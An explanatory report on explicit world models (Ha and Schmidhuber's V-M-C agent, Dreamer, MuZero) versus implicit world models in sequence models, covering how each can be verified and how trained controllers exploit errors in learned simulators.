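# Explicit world models and the implicit world models of sequence models

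## What explicit and implicit world models are, and what verifying them means

A world model is whatever in an AI system represents the states of an environment and how those states change. An explicit world model is a separate network that engineers train to predict what follows each action. The system uses these predictions to plan, or to practise without acting in the real environment. Other systems, including large language models, learn only to continue sequences, but their predictions may still follow the rules of the world their training sequences came from. The rules that these predictions appear to follow are an implicit world model. No separate component holds them, and engineers did not choose where in the system they would be represented. This difference matters for verification because a checker can run only the explicit model on its own.

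*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) begins its account of the term with the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events. In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber applied a similar idea to artificial agents, with a recurrent neural network (one that carries a memory from step to step) that learned to predict an agent's environment. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) built on this work with an agent made of a large world model and a small controller. A 2026 survey, also titled *World Models*, credits Ha and Schmidhuber with making the formulation influential in modern deep learning.

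### States, actions and two kinds of function

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards. The environment is whatever the agent acts on. At step $t$ it is in some state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. That move is a transition. For a fixed environment, Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the rule behind it as a probability distribution:

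$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The agent receives an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image, which rarely reveals the whole state. Its history, $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, is the sequence of its observations and actions so far, and its policy is the rule that turns a history into the next action.

An explicit world model is an approximation of $p$ that a program can call. It takes a state and an action and returns the next state, or probabilities over next states. To plan, the program calls the model repeatedly to simulate candidate sequences of actions, compares the outcomes, and picks the best sequence. Each simulated run is called a rollout, a term also used for runs in the real environment.

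A sequence model is a different type of function. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) defines it as $M: \Sigma^* \to \Delta(\Sigma)$, where $\Sigma$ is the set of possible actions, $\Sigma^*$ is the set of all finite sequences of them, and $\Delta(\Sigma)$ is the set of probability distributions over the next action. The function neither takes a state as input nor returns one. In practice, the units are tokens, the pieces into which a text or list of moves is split, and training by next-token prediction adjusts the network to give a high probability to the token that came next.

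### A corridor with three squares

Take a corridor with squares 1, 2 and 3. A walker starts on square 1 and can move left (L) or right (R), but not through the end walls. The explicit world model is a table:

| Square | Move | Next square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 2 |
| 2 | L | 1 |
| 2 | R | 3 |
| 3 | L | 2 |

A finite set of states with fixed rules for moving between them, like this one, is a finite automaton. To verify the table, a checker compares its four entries with the corridor. This check covers walks of every length, because even a walk of a million steps only repeats those four transitions.

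We can train a sequence model on lists of moves such as RLRRL, with no mention of squares. The walker is always on square 2 after an odd number of moves, where it has two options, and at one end after an even number, where it has one. A history of 20 moves therefore contains ten free choices, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ valid histories of that length. There are over a million for 40 moves and about a quadrillion for 100.

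Grouping histories would reduce this number, but the checker cannot assume that doing so is valid for the sequence model. R and RRL both end on square 2, so the same moves are legal after each (automata theory calls such histories Myhill-Nerode equivalent). The table represents square 2 as one state, so the two histories are automatically equivalent there. The sequence model receives two different strings, and nothing in how it was built prevents it from allowing both L and R after the short one but giving L almost no probability after the long one.

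A good average score doesn't help much either. Balogh and Jelasity repeat a warning from earlier work that a completely wrong model can have high next-token accuracy. Suppose the corridor has 100 squares and a model ignores its input, always giving L and R a probability of one half each. On a long random walk, the walker is at an end about one step in a hundred, so roughly 99.5% of the model's probability goes to legal moves, even though the model has no representation of position.

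Even perfect behaviour does not reveal the mechanism that produces it. In the three-square corridor, a model could allow both L and R after an odd number of moves, only the reverse of the last move after an even number, and only R at the start. This rule always gives the right answer without using the square. Whether a network that computed it would "have" the corridor inside it is partly a matter of description, since the parity and the last move together determine the square. But which rule the network computes matters a good deal for testing, because different rules fail in different situations.

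Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied this for the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. One of their automata is a corridor of $n$ squares, except that a move into a wall leaves the walker in place, where the table above has no entry. They prove that a transformer with only two layers can give the walker's position after every move, for any corridor size and sequence length, without stepping through the moves one at a time, though one of the network's internal widths has to grow with the length of the sequence. So a sequence model can in principle be exactly right about a corridor. In their experiments, ordinary training found such shortcuts for a wide variety of automata, but the shortcuts generalised poorly to inputs unlike the training data, including sequences of unseen length, so a model that handles all 1,024 histories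 of twenty moves correctly could still fail on a history of forty.

### A learned latent state is no table

The corridor example makes explicit models look easier to inspect than the ones researchers train. Its four transitions fit in a table, whereas trained models start from images or other raw observations. An encoder compresses these into a latent state $z_t$, a vector of real numbers that represents the situation, and a dynamics model predicts the next vector from the current one and an action, $p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$. These vectors vary continuously, so there is no list of entries to read through. For example, two photographs of square 2 in different light may give two different vectors.

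The problem with R and RRL can also recur here, because the encoder in Zhu's general definition takes the whole history as input, $z_t = \phi(h_t)$. Nothing guarantees that two histories ending on the same square will produce the same vector, or even vectors that the dynamics model treats alike. Zhu cautions against confusing the latent state with the true state, since the two need not correspond one to one.

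Accurate prediction of latent states is limited evidence that a world model is good, because a model can predict them perfectly and still be useless for choosing an action. Zhu gives the example of an encoder that maps every history to the same constant $c$, so that the dynamics model only has to predict $c$ again. To exclude such cases, Zhu defines a latent state as control sufficient if an agent that acts on it can do as well as an agent that acts on the full history. This is the right criterion, but it is hard to test, because in most environments of interest nobody knows how well the best agent would do.

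A learned explicit model keeps its interface. A tester can encode a situation, have the model predict the result of an action, carry out that action in the real environment, and compare the prediction with the encoding of the actual result. If the two differ, the tester can identify the call that produced the error. The tester can also try to bound the model's output mathematically over a whole region of latent vectors. The corresponding checks on a sequence model have to use either histories or the network's internal activations.

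### Three questions

"Verifying a world model" can mean at least three things, and a positive answer to one does not carry over to the others.

1. Does the model match the world?
2. Is the behaviour acceptable according to the model?
3. Does the behaviour come from that model?

Somebody has to walk the corridor to check whether the corridor table matches it. If a caretaker has locked the door between squares 2 and 3, the table is wrong. A model can also match its environment to different degrees. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) ranks claims about models in three levels. A plausible model has consistent states, a controllable model responds correctly to interventions, and an actionable model is useful for decisions. For example, a video model could be plausible because it produces convincing footage of a walker in a corridor, but not controllable because the walker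 drifts left after the command R.

As an example of verifying acceptable behaviour, suppose that square 3 is the top of a staircase and a robot must never enter it. The robot's policy is to move R on square 1 and L on square 2. Two lookups in the table prove that the robot never reaches square 3, however long it runs. This guarantee is relative to the model, because it assumes that the corridor behaves as the table describes. If the floor is slippery and the command L sometimes carries the robot to the right, the robot can fall down the stairs even though the proof is still valid.

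Planning can make a mismatch worse. Suppose the goal is to reach square 3 quickly, and the table contains a false fifth entry in which L leads from square 1 straight to square 3. A planner that searches for the shortest route will choose that entry every time and walk into the wall. This is model exploitation, in which a plan or policy scores well because of the model's errors but does badly in the real environment.

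A system can have a world model without using it to choose its actions. A robot could store the correct table but choose its moves with a policy that never reads it, and then proofs about plans made with the table would not apply to the robot's behaviour. When a planner picks actions by calling an explicit model, an engineer can confirm this by logging the calls. A policy that is trained inside a model and then acts without it is less directly connected to the model, because the model's errors have shaped the policy but there are no longer any calls to log. Zhu describes an intermediate design, a robot-control system named Fast-WAM, which learns to predict future video frames together with actions. At run time it can skip the frame prediction and remain competitive with systems that predict both.

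For implicit models, this is the hardest of the three questions. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact, such as the walker's square, from a network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network's output depends on it. Balogh and Jelasity report that in most of their chess-playing sequence models, the board positions they decoded had no causal role in predicting the next token.

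Li and colleagues try to define when a probe has found a world model. They split the network in two and say that the activations in between contain a world model if a function from a restricted, simple class (often the linear functions) maps them to a simplified description of the world. Their definition does not require the network to simulate the results of actions. They also do not accept accuracy as proof, because a program that looks up the next tic-tac-toe board in a stored list of move sequences could be perfectly accurate, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

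To exclude trivial cases, they count a world model as learned only if no equally simple function could recover the same state directly from the raw input. The three-square corridor fails this condition because the square is always 1 plus the number of R moves minus the number of L moves, which is a linear function of the list of moves. Finding the square in a network's activations with a linear probe would therefore be no evidence that the network had learned a world model. In the version of Liu and colleagues, moves into a wall have no effect, so this sum does not always give the correct square, and the same finding would be some evidence.

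### Rival uses of the words

None of these terms has a settled meaning. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that even "world model" lacks a precise definition, and Li and colleagues call the phrase overloaded. By their criteria, the network that Ha and Schmidhuber named a world model does not necessarily contain one.

Definitions of "explicit" and "implicit" also vary. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) calls a model explicit if it has learned transitions that "can be directly queried", and implicit if it offers no standalone dynamics function. *A Step Toward World Models* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of robotic manipulation, counts any system as implicit world modelling if it maps sensory inputs directly to actions without an explicit representation of the environment's states or dynamics. This second definition covers both language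 models and robot policies.

Other papers define the two terms differently. *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026) uses "explicit" for simulators that people program by hand and "implicit" for any learned dynamics, which would make Ha and Schmidhuber's model implicit. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) applies the words to a video generator's memory, where an implicit state is a managed buffer of past frames and an explicit state is a compact vector that the network keeps updating.

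This report calls a world model explicit if a separate function maps a state and an action to a next state, which is close to Oh's wording. The function can be written by people or learned by a network, and the states can be squares or vectors. Oh classifies the video model Genie and the robot-planning model V-JEPA 2-AC as implicit, but they count as explicit here because, by Oh's own description, both predict the next latent state from earlier ones and an action. A robot policy that maps images directly to motor commands has no explicit model. That does not imply that it has an implicit one, which has to be tested by experiment.

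The criterion admits degrees. Suppose engineers train one sequence model on records in which observations and actions alternate. Zhu shows with the chain rule of probability that next-token prediction on such records covers two jobs at once (leaving out the task description that Zhu also includes):

$$p(o_{t+1}, a_t \mid h_t) = \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The factor $\pi$ is a policy, and the other factor predicts the consequence of an action. A tester can query that prediction, which the corridor model trained only on moves doesn't allow. But the query requires a history, whereas an explicit model takes a state, and the same weights also produce the policy.

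World models are even more scattered in agents built on language models. According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), the partial world models in such agents are usually spread across prompts, network weights, databases, tools and controller code, which makes them hard to inspect and update. If asked in plain words where a walker on square 2 ends up after moving right, such an agent will probably answer correctly. This exchange has the same form as a call to an explicit model, but it does not show that the agent uses the same knowledge when it has to walk the corridor itself.

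## Ha and Schmidhuber's agent trained inside its own model

Ha and Schmidhuber tested their agent on two games. For one, they trained the agent's policy entirely inside an explicit world model, moved it to the real game, and published its scores in the model and in the game. The preprint *World Models* and the conference paper *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) both describe the experiments, and their scores agree.

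### V, M and C

The agent has a vision part V, a memory part M and a controller C.

V receives each frame as 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers. It reduces the frame to a latent vector $z$ of 32 numbers in the driving game and 64 in the shooting game. V is a variational autoencoder, which has two networks. The encoder turns a frame into a mean and a spread for each entry of $z$, and the program draws $z$ at random from the normal distributions that these define. The decoder reconstructs the frame from $z$. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixels, plus a penalty on distributions far from a standard normal one. The penalty limits how much information $z$ can carry and makes the system more robust to the unrealistic vectors that M sometimes produces.

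V is trained without regard to the task. In the shooting game, it reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls, which doesn't affect play. In the driving game, it failed to reproduce the road tiles that earn the agent points.

A single frame does not show how fast a car is moving, so the agent also needs a memory. M is a recurrent network of a type called LSTM. It carries a hidden state $h_t$ from step to step and updates it from the latest latent vector and action. Its output is a probability distribution over the next latent vector:

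$$P(z_{t+1} \mid a_t, z_t, h_t)$$

M outputs a distribution because some events in the games are all-or-nothing. If a monster might or might not shoot, a network that has to give one best guess will tend to predict the average, a half-present fireball that never occurs in the game. M uses a mixture density network, which describes each entry $z_i$ of the next vector as a weighted sum of five normal distributions:

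$$p(z_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} w_{i,k}\, \mathcal{N}(z_i;\, \mu_{i,k}, \sigma_{i,k}^2)$$

One component can then represent the case in which the monster shoots and another the case in which it doesn't. In the driving game, M outputs a weight, mean and spread for each of five components for each of 32 entries, which makes 480 numbers per step.

C is a linear function of the latent vector and the hidden state, placed end to end:

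$$a_t = W_c\,[z_t\; h_t] + b_c$$

In the driving game it has three outputs (steering, accelerator and brake), and each is a weighted sum of 32 + 256 = 288 inputs plus a constant. That gives 3 × 288 + 3 = 867 parameters, a tiny share of the whole agent:

| Part | Parameters, driving game | Parameters, shooting game |
|---|---|---|
| V | 4,348,547 | 4,446,915 |
| M | 422,368 | 1,678,785 |
| C | 867 | 1,088 |

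Ha and Schmidhuber trained V and then M by gradient descent on 10,000 episodes of random play, without using rewards. They trained C with CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which needs only a total score per episode and no gradients. CMA-ES keeps a normal distribution over settings of C's parameters. In each generation it draws 64 settings, runs each for 16 episodes, and ranks them by average score. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the best settings and reshapes the distribution to favour the directions in which they lie. The method works well for up to a few thousand parameters, which is one reason to keep C small.

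### Driving with M's memory

The driving game, CarRacing-v0, generates a new track for every episode and rewards the agent for covering as many road tiles as it can in little time. Solving it requires an average of at least 900 points over 100 tracks. The agent scored 906 ± 21 with V and M (± gives the standard deviation across tracks). When C received only $z_t$, the score fell to 632 ± 251, and the car wobbled and missed sharp corners. Adding a layer of 40 units to this version of C, which raised its parameter count to 1,443, brought the score to 788 ± 141. The best earlier result on the public leaderboard was 838 ± 11. The full agent averaged 900.46 over 1,024 tracks, just above the 900-point threshold.

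At each step of this experiment's published loop, V encodes the frame, C computes an action from $z_t$ and $h_t$, the game advances, and M updates its hidden state. The agent never samples a future from M's predicted distribution or compares actions, and it uses M's hidden state only as extra input features for C. Ha's instructions for rerunning the code, *world models experiments* (2018), call this arrangement model predictive control, although that name usually refers to searching over simulated futures.

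M did not reduce the amount of driving in the actual game either, because CMA-ES scored its candidates there. It ran 64 × 16 = 1,024 episodes per generation for 1,800 generations, or about 1.8 million episodes in total.

Most of the improvement from 632 to 906 seems to come from giving the agent a memory, rather than from what M learned about the future. Tallec and colleagues (2018), in a blog post also titled *World Models*, rebuilt the agent and left M untrained, with its random initial weights. The agent scored 870 ± 120, against 860 ± 120 with a trained M. Their explanation is that even a random recurrent network retains some information about past frames, and so about the car's speed, which a single frame doesn't show. They had less computing power than the original experiment and did not reach 906, so training M might still matter for the last few dozen points.

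Risi and Stanley (2019), in *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models*, dropped the prediction objective altogether. They randomly mutated the weights of V, M and C and selected agents by their driving scores alone. After 1,200 generations, their best agent scored 903 ± 72. When they left V and M at random weights and evolved only C, the agents did not learn to drive. Tallec and colleagues had trained their V, so the two results together suggest that the agent needs a useful encoding of the frame but not a memory trained to predict.

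Even so, Risi and Stanley found that the evolved memory's activity anticipated situations that call for a quick reaction, such as sharp turns. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, deliberately encouraged this effect. They limited how often an agent could observe the real environment, so that a network inside the agent had to supply the missing observations. The network came to work as a world model and helped the agent with its task, although its training included no prediction loss. This is a borderline case because the network is a separate component, as in an explicit world model, but it learned to model the environment as a by-product of another objective, as implicit models do.

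CarRacing is therefore weak evidence that the agent's behaviour comes from the model. C reads M's hidden state at every step, but it may be using that state only to estimate the car's speed.

### Replacing the game with M

The shooting game leaves less room for doubt, because C was trained only inside M. The game, Take Cover, is a scenario in VizDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom. Monsters at the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the agent must dodge them by moving left or right. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average score of 750 over 100 episodes counts as solving the task.

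To replace the game, M must also determine when an episode ends, so Ha and Schmidhuber trained it to predict whether the agent dies in the next frame, along with the next latent vector. The program ends an episode when M's predicted probability of death is above 50%. They found this cutoff more stable than randomly drawing the outcome from that probability, since death is unlikely at any given step.

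To train C inside M, the program begins with a latent vector from the start of an episode. C chooses an action, M computes a distribution over the next latent vector, and the program draws one vector from it and feeds it back to C and M. V isn't needed because there are no images. In this game, C receives the 64 latent numbers and the LSTM's two internal vectors of 512 numbers each. It has a single output and no constant term, so it has 64 + 512 + 512 = 1,088 parameters. The program divides the output's range into thirds for left, stay and right.

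According to *World Models*, M learned from recordings of random play to move the agent left on the command to go left, stop it at the side walls, and keep several fireballs on their separate paths. It did not reliably preserve the number of monsters. Although CMA-ES had never run a candidate in the real game, the best controller trained inside M survived an average of 1,092 steps there, above the 750 required and the 820 of the best leaderboard entry.

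### How C extinguished the fireballs

In Ha and Schmidhuber's initial experiments, however, C learned to move in ways that worked in M but not in the real game, a problem known as model exploitation. In some rollouts, its movements kept the monsters inside M from ever shooting. In others, its movements extinguished fireballs as they formed.

M was trained only on random play, in which the agent survives about 210 steps on average, so its training data had few examples of an agent that moves with purpose and stays alive. M's predictions are least reliable in such unfamiliar situations, and CMA-ES pushes C towards them whenever the errors raise the score. If M wrongly predicts that the agent will die in some corner of the room, the error does little damage because C learns to avoid that corner, but C learns to go there every time if M wrongly predicts that the agent will survive.

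C's access to M's hidden state makes this easier. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this access to letting a player read the game engine's memory. M computes its distribution over the next step from $z_t$, $h_t$ and $a_t$. C receives $z_t$ and $h_t$ and chooses $a_t$, so inside M it has all the information that determines the odds of a fireball. Its action also affects the next hidden state, so C can steer M towards states in which fireballs are rare. In the real game, M still runs and passes its hidden state to C, but the monsters follow the game's own program, which C cannot read or steer in this way.

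### Turning up the temperature

Their remedy was to make M more random. A temperature parameter $\tau$ controls how widely the program's draws of the next latent vector vary. At $\tau = 1$, the program samples from M's distribution as trained. The standard way to apply other values is to raise each mixture weight to the power $1/\tau$, rescale the weights to sum to one, and multiply the variances by $\tau$.

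Suppose, for illustration, that M gives a weight of 0.9 to "no fireball" and 0.1 to "fireball". At $\tau = 0.1$ the chance of a fireball falls to about one in 3.5 billion, and at $\tau = 0.5$ to about 1%. At $\tau = 1.15$ it rises to 13%, and at $\tau = 1.30$ to 16%. Low temperatures can therefore remove whole kinds of event as well as noise.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained C inside M at five temperatures and tested each controller in the real game over 100 episodes. The last column gives the score in M minus the score in the game.

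| Temperature | Score in M | Score in the game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | +1893 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | +1864 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | +277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 | – |

At a temperature of 0.10, the controller, C, survives almost to the limit inside M but only 193 steps in the game, fewer than the random policy's 210. That difference is small compared with the variation between episodes, so it is safer to conclude only that C does no better than random. At this temperature the monsters inside M don't shoot, whatever the agent does, because the sampling never reaches the mixture components in which fireballs form. C can therefore hardly learn to dodge fireballs.

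At a temperature of 1.00, M generates fireballs again and the controller already passes 750 in the game, but it still scores 277 steps higher inside M. At 1.15 it scores higher in the game, because fireballs inside M now follow less predictable paths than real ones and sometimes kill the agent through bad luck alone. At 1.30 the two scores nearly agree, but the controller does worse in the game than at 1.15 and only just solves the task. It does take fewer risks, and its scores vary much less. A small gap between imagined and real scores therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy, since M can also accurately predict how a mediocre policy will score.

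Randomness limits exploitation because a trick like extinguishing fireballs depends on M responding in a particular way to a particular series of moves. If M's random draws vary enough, the same moves lead to different results in each of the 16 episodes that CMA-ES averages, and the trick no longer earns a high score reliably. Dodging works against many different fireballs, so its score falls less. But noise does not correct M's errors, and too much of it makes the environment too hard to learn from.

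The results are also less precise than they appear in the table. With a standard deviation near 550, an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 55 steps. The temperature of 1.15 beats 1.00 by 224 steps, about three standard errors of the difference, so chance variation in the test episodes is unlikely to explain the gap. However, the table gives only one result per temperature, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary between training runs. The code that Ha later released uses 1.25, and *world models experiments* states that it should average over 900 steps in the game, which is between the scores in the neighbouring rows.

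A developer who saw only the scores inside M would have chosen a temperature of 0.10, the setting in the table that did worst in the real game. Finding that 1.15 was better required real episodes. So although CMA-ES never used the real game, the choice of temperature depended on results from it.

### Can exploitation be avoided?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a definition of exploitation that fits this case. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in the real environment, with later rewards discounted, and $J_{T'}(\pi)$ the same quantity in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

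$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

This means the policy that is actually worse scores higher in the model. If $\pi$ dodges fireballs and $\pi'$ extinguishes them, $\pi'$ can score higher in M while $\pi$ scores higher in the game. The controller trained at temperature 0.10 failed in a different way. If no monster ever shoots, nearly every policy gets the maximum score, so there is no ranking to reverse. The paper calls a model trivial when all policies score the same in it.

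The paper's main result is that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, exploitation is essentially unavoidable once the set of available policies is large enough, unless the model is trivial or ranks all the policies exactly as the real environment does. The theorem does not apply directly to M, which works with continuous vectors, but the result is a reason to doubt that a better temperature would have removed every exploit. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a weaker guarantee against exploitation holds.

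Short horizons seem to help in practice too. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a planner that plans only a short way ahead in a learned model and replans at every step. On a two-link pendulum swing-up task, predicted and actual returns differed little over three training runs with ten test episodes each. By contrast, a single episode of C's training inside M could last 2,100 steps, with every prediction built on earlier ones.

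### Measuring the gap

The table of temperatures was possible only because M is explicit. The same controller can play in both M and the game under the same scoring rule, so the difference between its scores can be measured. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends a related test, checking whether learned environments rank policies in the same order as reality does. Both tests require real episodes, and a recent experiment gives an idea of how badly evaluation can go without them.

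Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained a policy inside a learned model of a much larger game, in which two teams of five heroes fight over towers and bases. Simulated episodes lasted 1,400 steps. Training went well at first, but then the policy's wins in the real game collapsed within a few updates. None of the quantities that Kieto tracked inside the model revealed the collapse, and their correlations with real wins during it were at most 0.37 in absolute value. Real kills and deaths tracked real wins closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.82, because the model rewarded safe play too highly and the policy was learning to stop fighting.

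The model predicted about the right number of tower falls on its own training data, but 1.79 times as many as occurred in the policy's games. Kieto kept retraining the model on the policy's newest real games and penalised the policy for departing from the best version so far. With both measures, the policy won 421 of 600 real games (70.2%) from one side of the map, up from 33.7%. It won none from the other side, but neither did the game's built-in opponent when it played against itself.

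This is a single-author report on one game, and the opponent still wins every game from the favourable side. But it supports the recommendation in *World Models* to alternate between real play and retraining M for any task too complicated for random play to explore. The project also played about 46,000 real games, most of them to choose between versions of the policy, which limits how far it supports training without the real environment.

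### M is a sequence model too

M is still much closer to a language model than a table of states would be. It belongs to a family of recurrent networks that researchers had used to generate handwriting and sketches, but Ha and Schmidhuber had it predict latent vectors instead of pen strokes. To generate an episode, the program samples an output from M and feeds it back as the next input. Language models generate text the same way, and in both cases a temperature setting adjusts the randomness.

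M also has the problem with histories that the corridor example illustrated, because it computes $h_t$ from all the frames and actions so far. To test M on a room with two monsters and a fireball halfway across, a tester has to supply a history that ends in that scene, or find a hidden state that represents it, instead of specifying the scene directly.

The corridor model is trained to predict the walker's next move, whereas M is given the agent's action and trained to predict what follows from it. A tester can therefore hold the history fixed, enter left, stay and right in turn, and compare the three predictions. Training M on random play also helps, because those moves were not responses to the game. A skilled player might move left because a fireball is coming from the right, and a model trained on such play could confuse the effects of the move with the circumstances that prompted it.

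Unlike a language model, M is also a separate component with the same inputs and outputs as a game. A program can therefore run M in place of the game, and an engineer can retrain or replace M without changing C's 1,088 parameters.

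## Dreamer, MuZero and joint-embedding models

M, the model in Ha and Schmidhuber's agent, predicts latent vectors that V's decoder can turn into frames, so a person can watch its predictions. Later explicit models kept M's basic interface but differ in how much of the world they are trained to reproduce. Dreamer's model has to reconstruct every frame. MuZero's has to predict only rewards, values and moves, and a joint-embedding model has to predict a future frame's encoding, not the frame itself. Reproducing less omits irrelevant detail but gives an outsider less to compare with the real environment.

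### Dreamer's recurrent state-space model

Dreamer is an agent that practises inside a learned model, as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller C did inside M. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe its third version. It uses a recurrent state-space model, whose latent state has a deterministic part $h_t$ and a random part $z_t$. A recurrent network computes $h_t$ from the previous state and action. The program then draws $z_t$ from one of two distributions, depending on whether it has a new frame $o_t$:

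$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

$$\text{posterior: } z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \qquad\qquad \text{prior: } z_t \sim p(z_t \mid h_t)$$

When the agent acts in the real environment, the posterior infers $z_t$ from the agent's memory and the latest frame. An imagined rollout has no frames, so the prior supplies $z_t$ instead. The deterministic part, $h_t$, carries information over many steps, and the random part, $z_t$, allows for more than one future. In the shooting game, $h_t$ might record that a monster is facing the agent, and $z_t$ whether it fires. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018), which used this design in an earlier agent, PlaNet, found that good planning needs both parts.

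Hafner and colleagues train the whole model with one loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \max\!\big(1,\, \mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p]\big) + 0.1\,\max\!\big(1,\, \mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)]\big)$$

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the frame, predicting the reward and predicting whether the episode continues. The other two use the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how far one distribution is from another. The operator sg ("stop gradient") holds its argument fixed, so the middle term moves the prior towards the posterior, which trains the model to predict. The last term moves the posterior towards the prior, which makes the encodings easier to predict.

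Too much of that pressure would push the encoder towards Zhu's useless case, in which every history has the same encoding. The last term therefore has a small weight, and both KL terms stop having any effect once the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). The reconstruction loss also discourages this outcome, because a decoder cannot recover different frames from identical encodings.

A monitor can also use the gap between prior and posterior, computing it at every step in the real environment. A large gap means that the new frame did not fit the model's prediction.

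To train the policy (the "actor"), the program starts from a recorded situation and alternates between the actor's choice of action and the prior's next state for 16 steps. A second network, the critic, estimates the rewards that would follow. The training target for step $t$ combines the two:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)\,v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}\big)$$

Here $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $v_t$ is the critic's estimate, $c_t$ is zero if the episode has ended, and $\gamma = 0.997$ discounts later rewards. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much the target relies on further imagined steps instead of the critic. At the last step, the target is the critic's estimate alone.

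Errors have less room to build up over 16 imagined steps than over the 2,100 steps of an episode inside M, but training the actor this way relies heavily on the critic. If every step earned the same reward, about 95% of the discounted total ($0.997^{16}$) would come after the imagined steps ended, and the critic would have to estimate it. Checking that all 16 steps match the game would therefore show little about whether the actor's training target was right.

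Dreamer also keeps acting in the real environment while it trains, so its model learns from the situations its current policy reaches. With one configuration, it outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. In Minecraft, every agent that Hafner and colleagues trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play. Diamonds are a standard test because a player has to make a long series of tools before mining one.

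Learning to reconstruct frames seems to help Dreamer. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues blocked either the reconstruction loss or the reward and value losses from shaping the latent state, and found that performance depended mostly on the reconstruction loss.

### Dreamer 4 and the diamonds

A robot would break things if it practised for weeks, which is one reason to learn from recordings alone. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play by human contractors, including their mouse and keyboard actions. The agent never played the game during training.

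Dreamer 4 replaces the recurrent network with a transformer. One network of 400 million parameters compresses frames, and another of 1.6 billion predicts the next compressed frame. The second network starts from random noise and removes it in four passes, using the last 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds of play, as context. A tester querying it about a situation therefore has to supply a recent history, much as with a sequence model.

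The same transformer also produces the policy and the predicted rewards, so the world model is not a separate network. Hafner and colleagues separated the functions by letting the policy draw on frames, actions and the current task, but preventing the predicted frames from drawing on the task. Otherwise the model might predict a diamond because the task was to find one. To avoid overly optimistic predictions, they also trained the frame predictions on a uniform sample of the recordings, without the extra successful sequences they used for the policy.

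In the final stage, reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts changes only the policy and value outputs. A penalty keeps the policy close to the one the agent first learned by imitating the recordings, which limits model exploitation.

Hafner and colleagues then ran 1,000 hour-long episodes in the real game, each in a new random world. They gave the agent its intermediate tasks in order. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%. It obtained a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven episodes, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 1.4%. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to obtain one. But no earlier agent had obtained a diamond by learning from recordings alone. OpenAI's VPT, which had about 100 times as much data, made sticks in 53% of episodes and rarely got further.

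### MuZero and value equivalence

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, took the opposite approach and left out the decoder. MuZero's model has three functions:

$$s^0 = \mathrm{enc}(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

The encoder turns past observations into a latent state. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and an action and returns a reward and the next latent state. The function $f$ takes a latent state and returns a probability for each possible action, along with a value that estimates future rewards.

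MuZero chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts at $s^0$ and follows a sequence of moves by calling $g$. When it reaches a state that the search has not visited, $f$ estimates the state's value, and the program updates the average value of each move that led there. The search favours moves with high averages, moves it has seldom tried and moves to which $f$ gives a high probability. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games, then picks a move according to how often the search tried each one.

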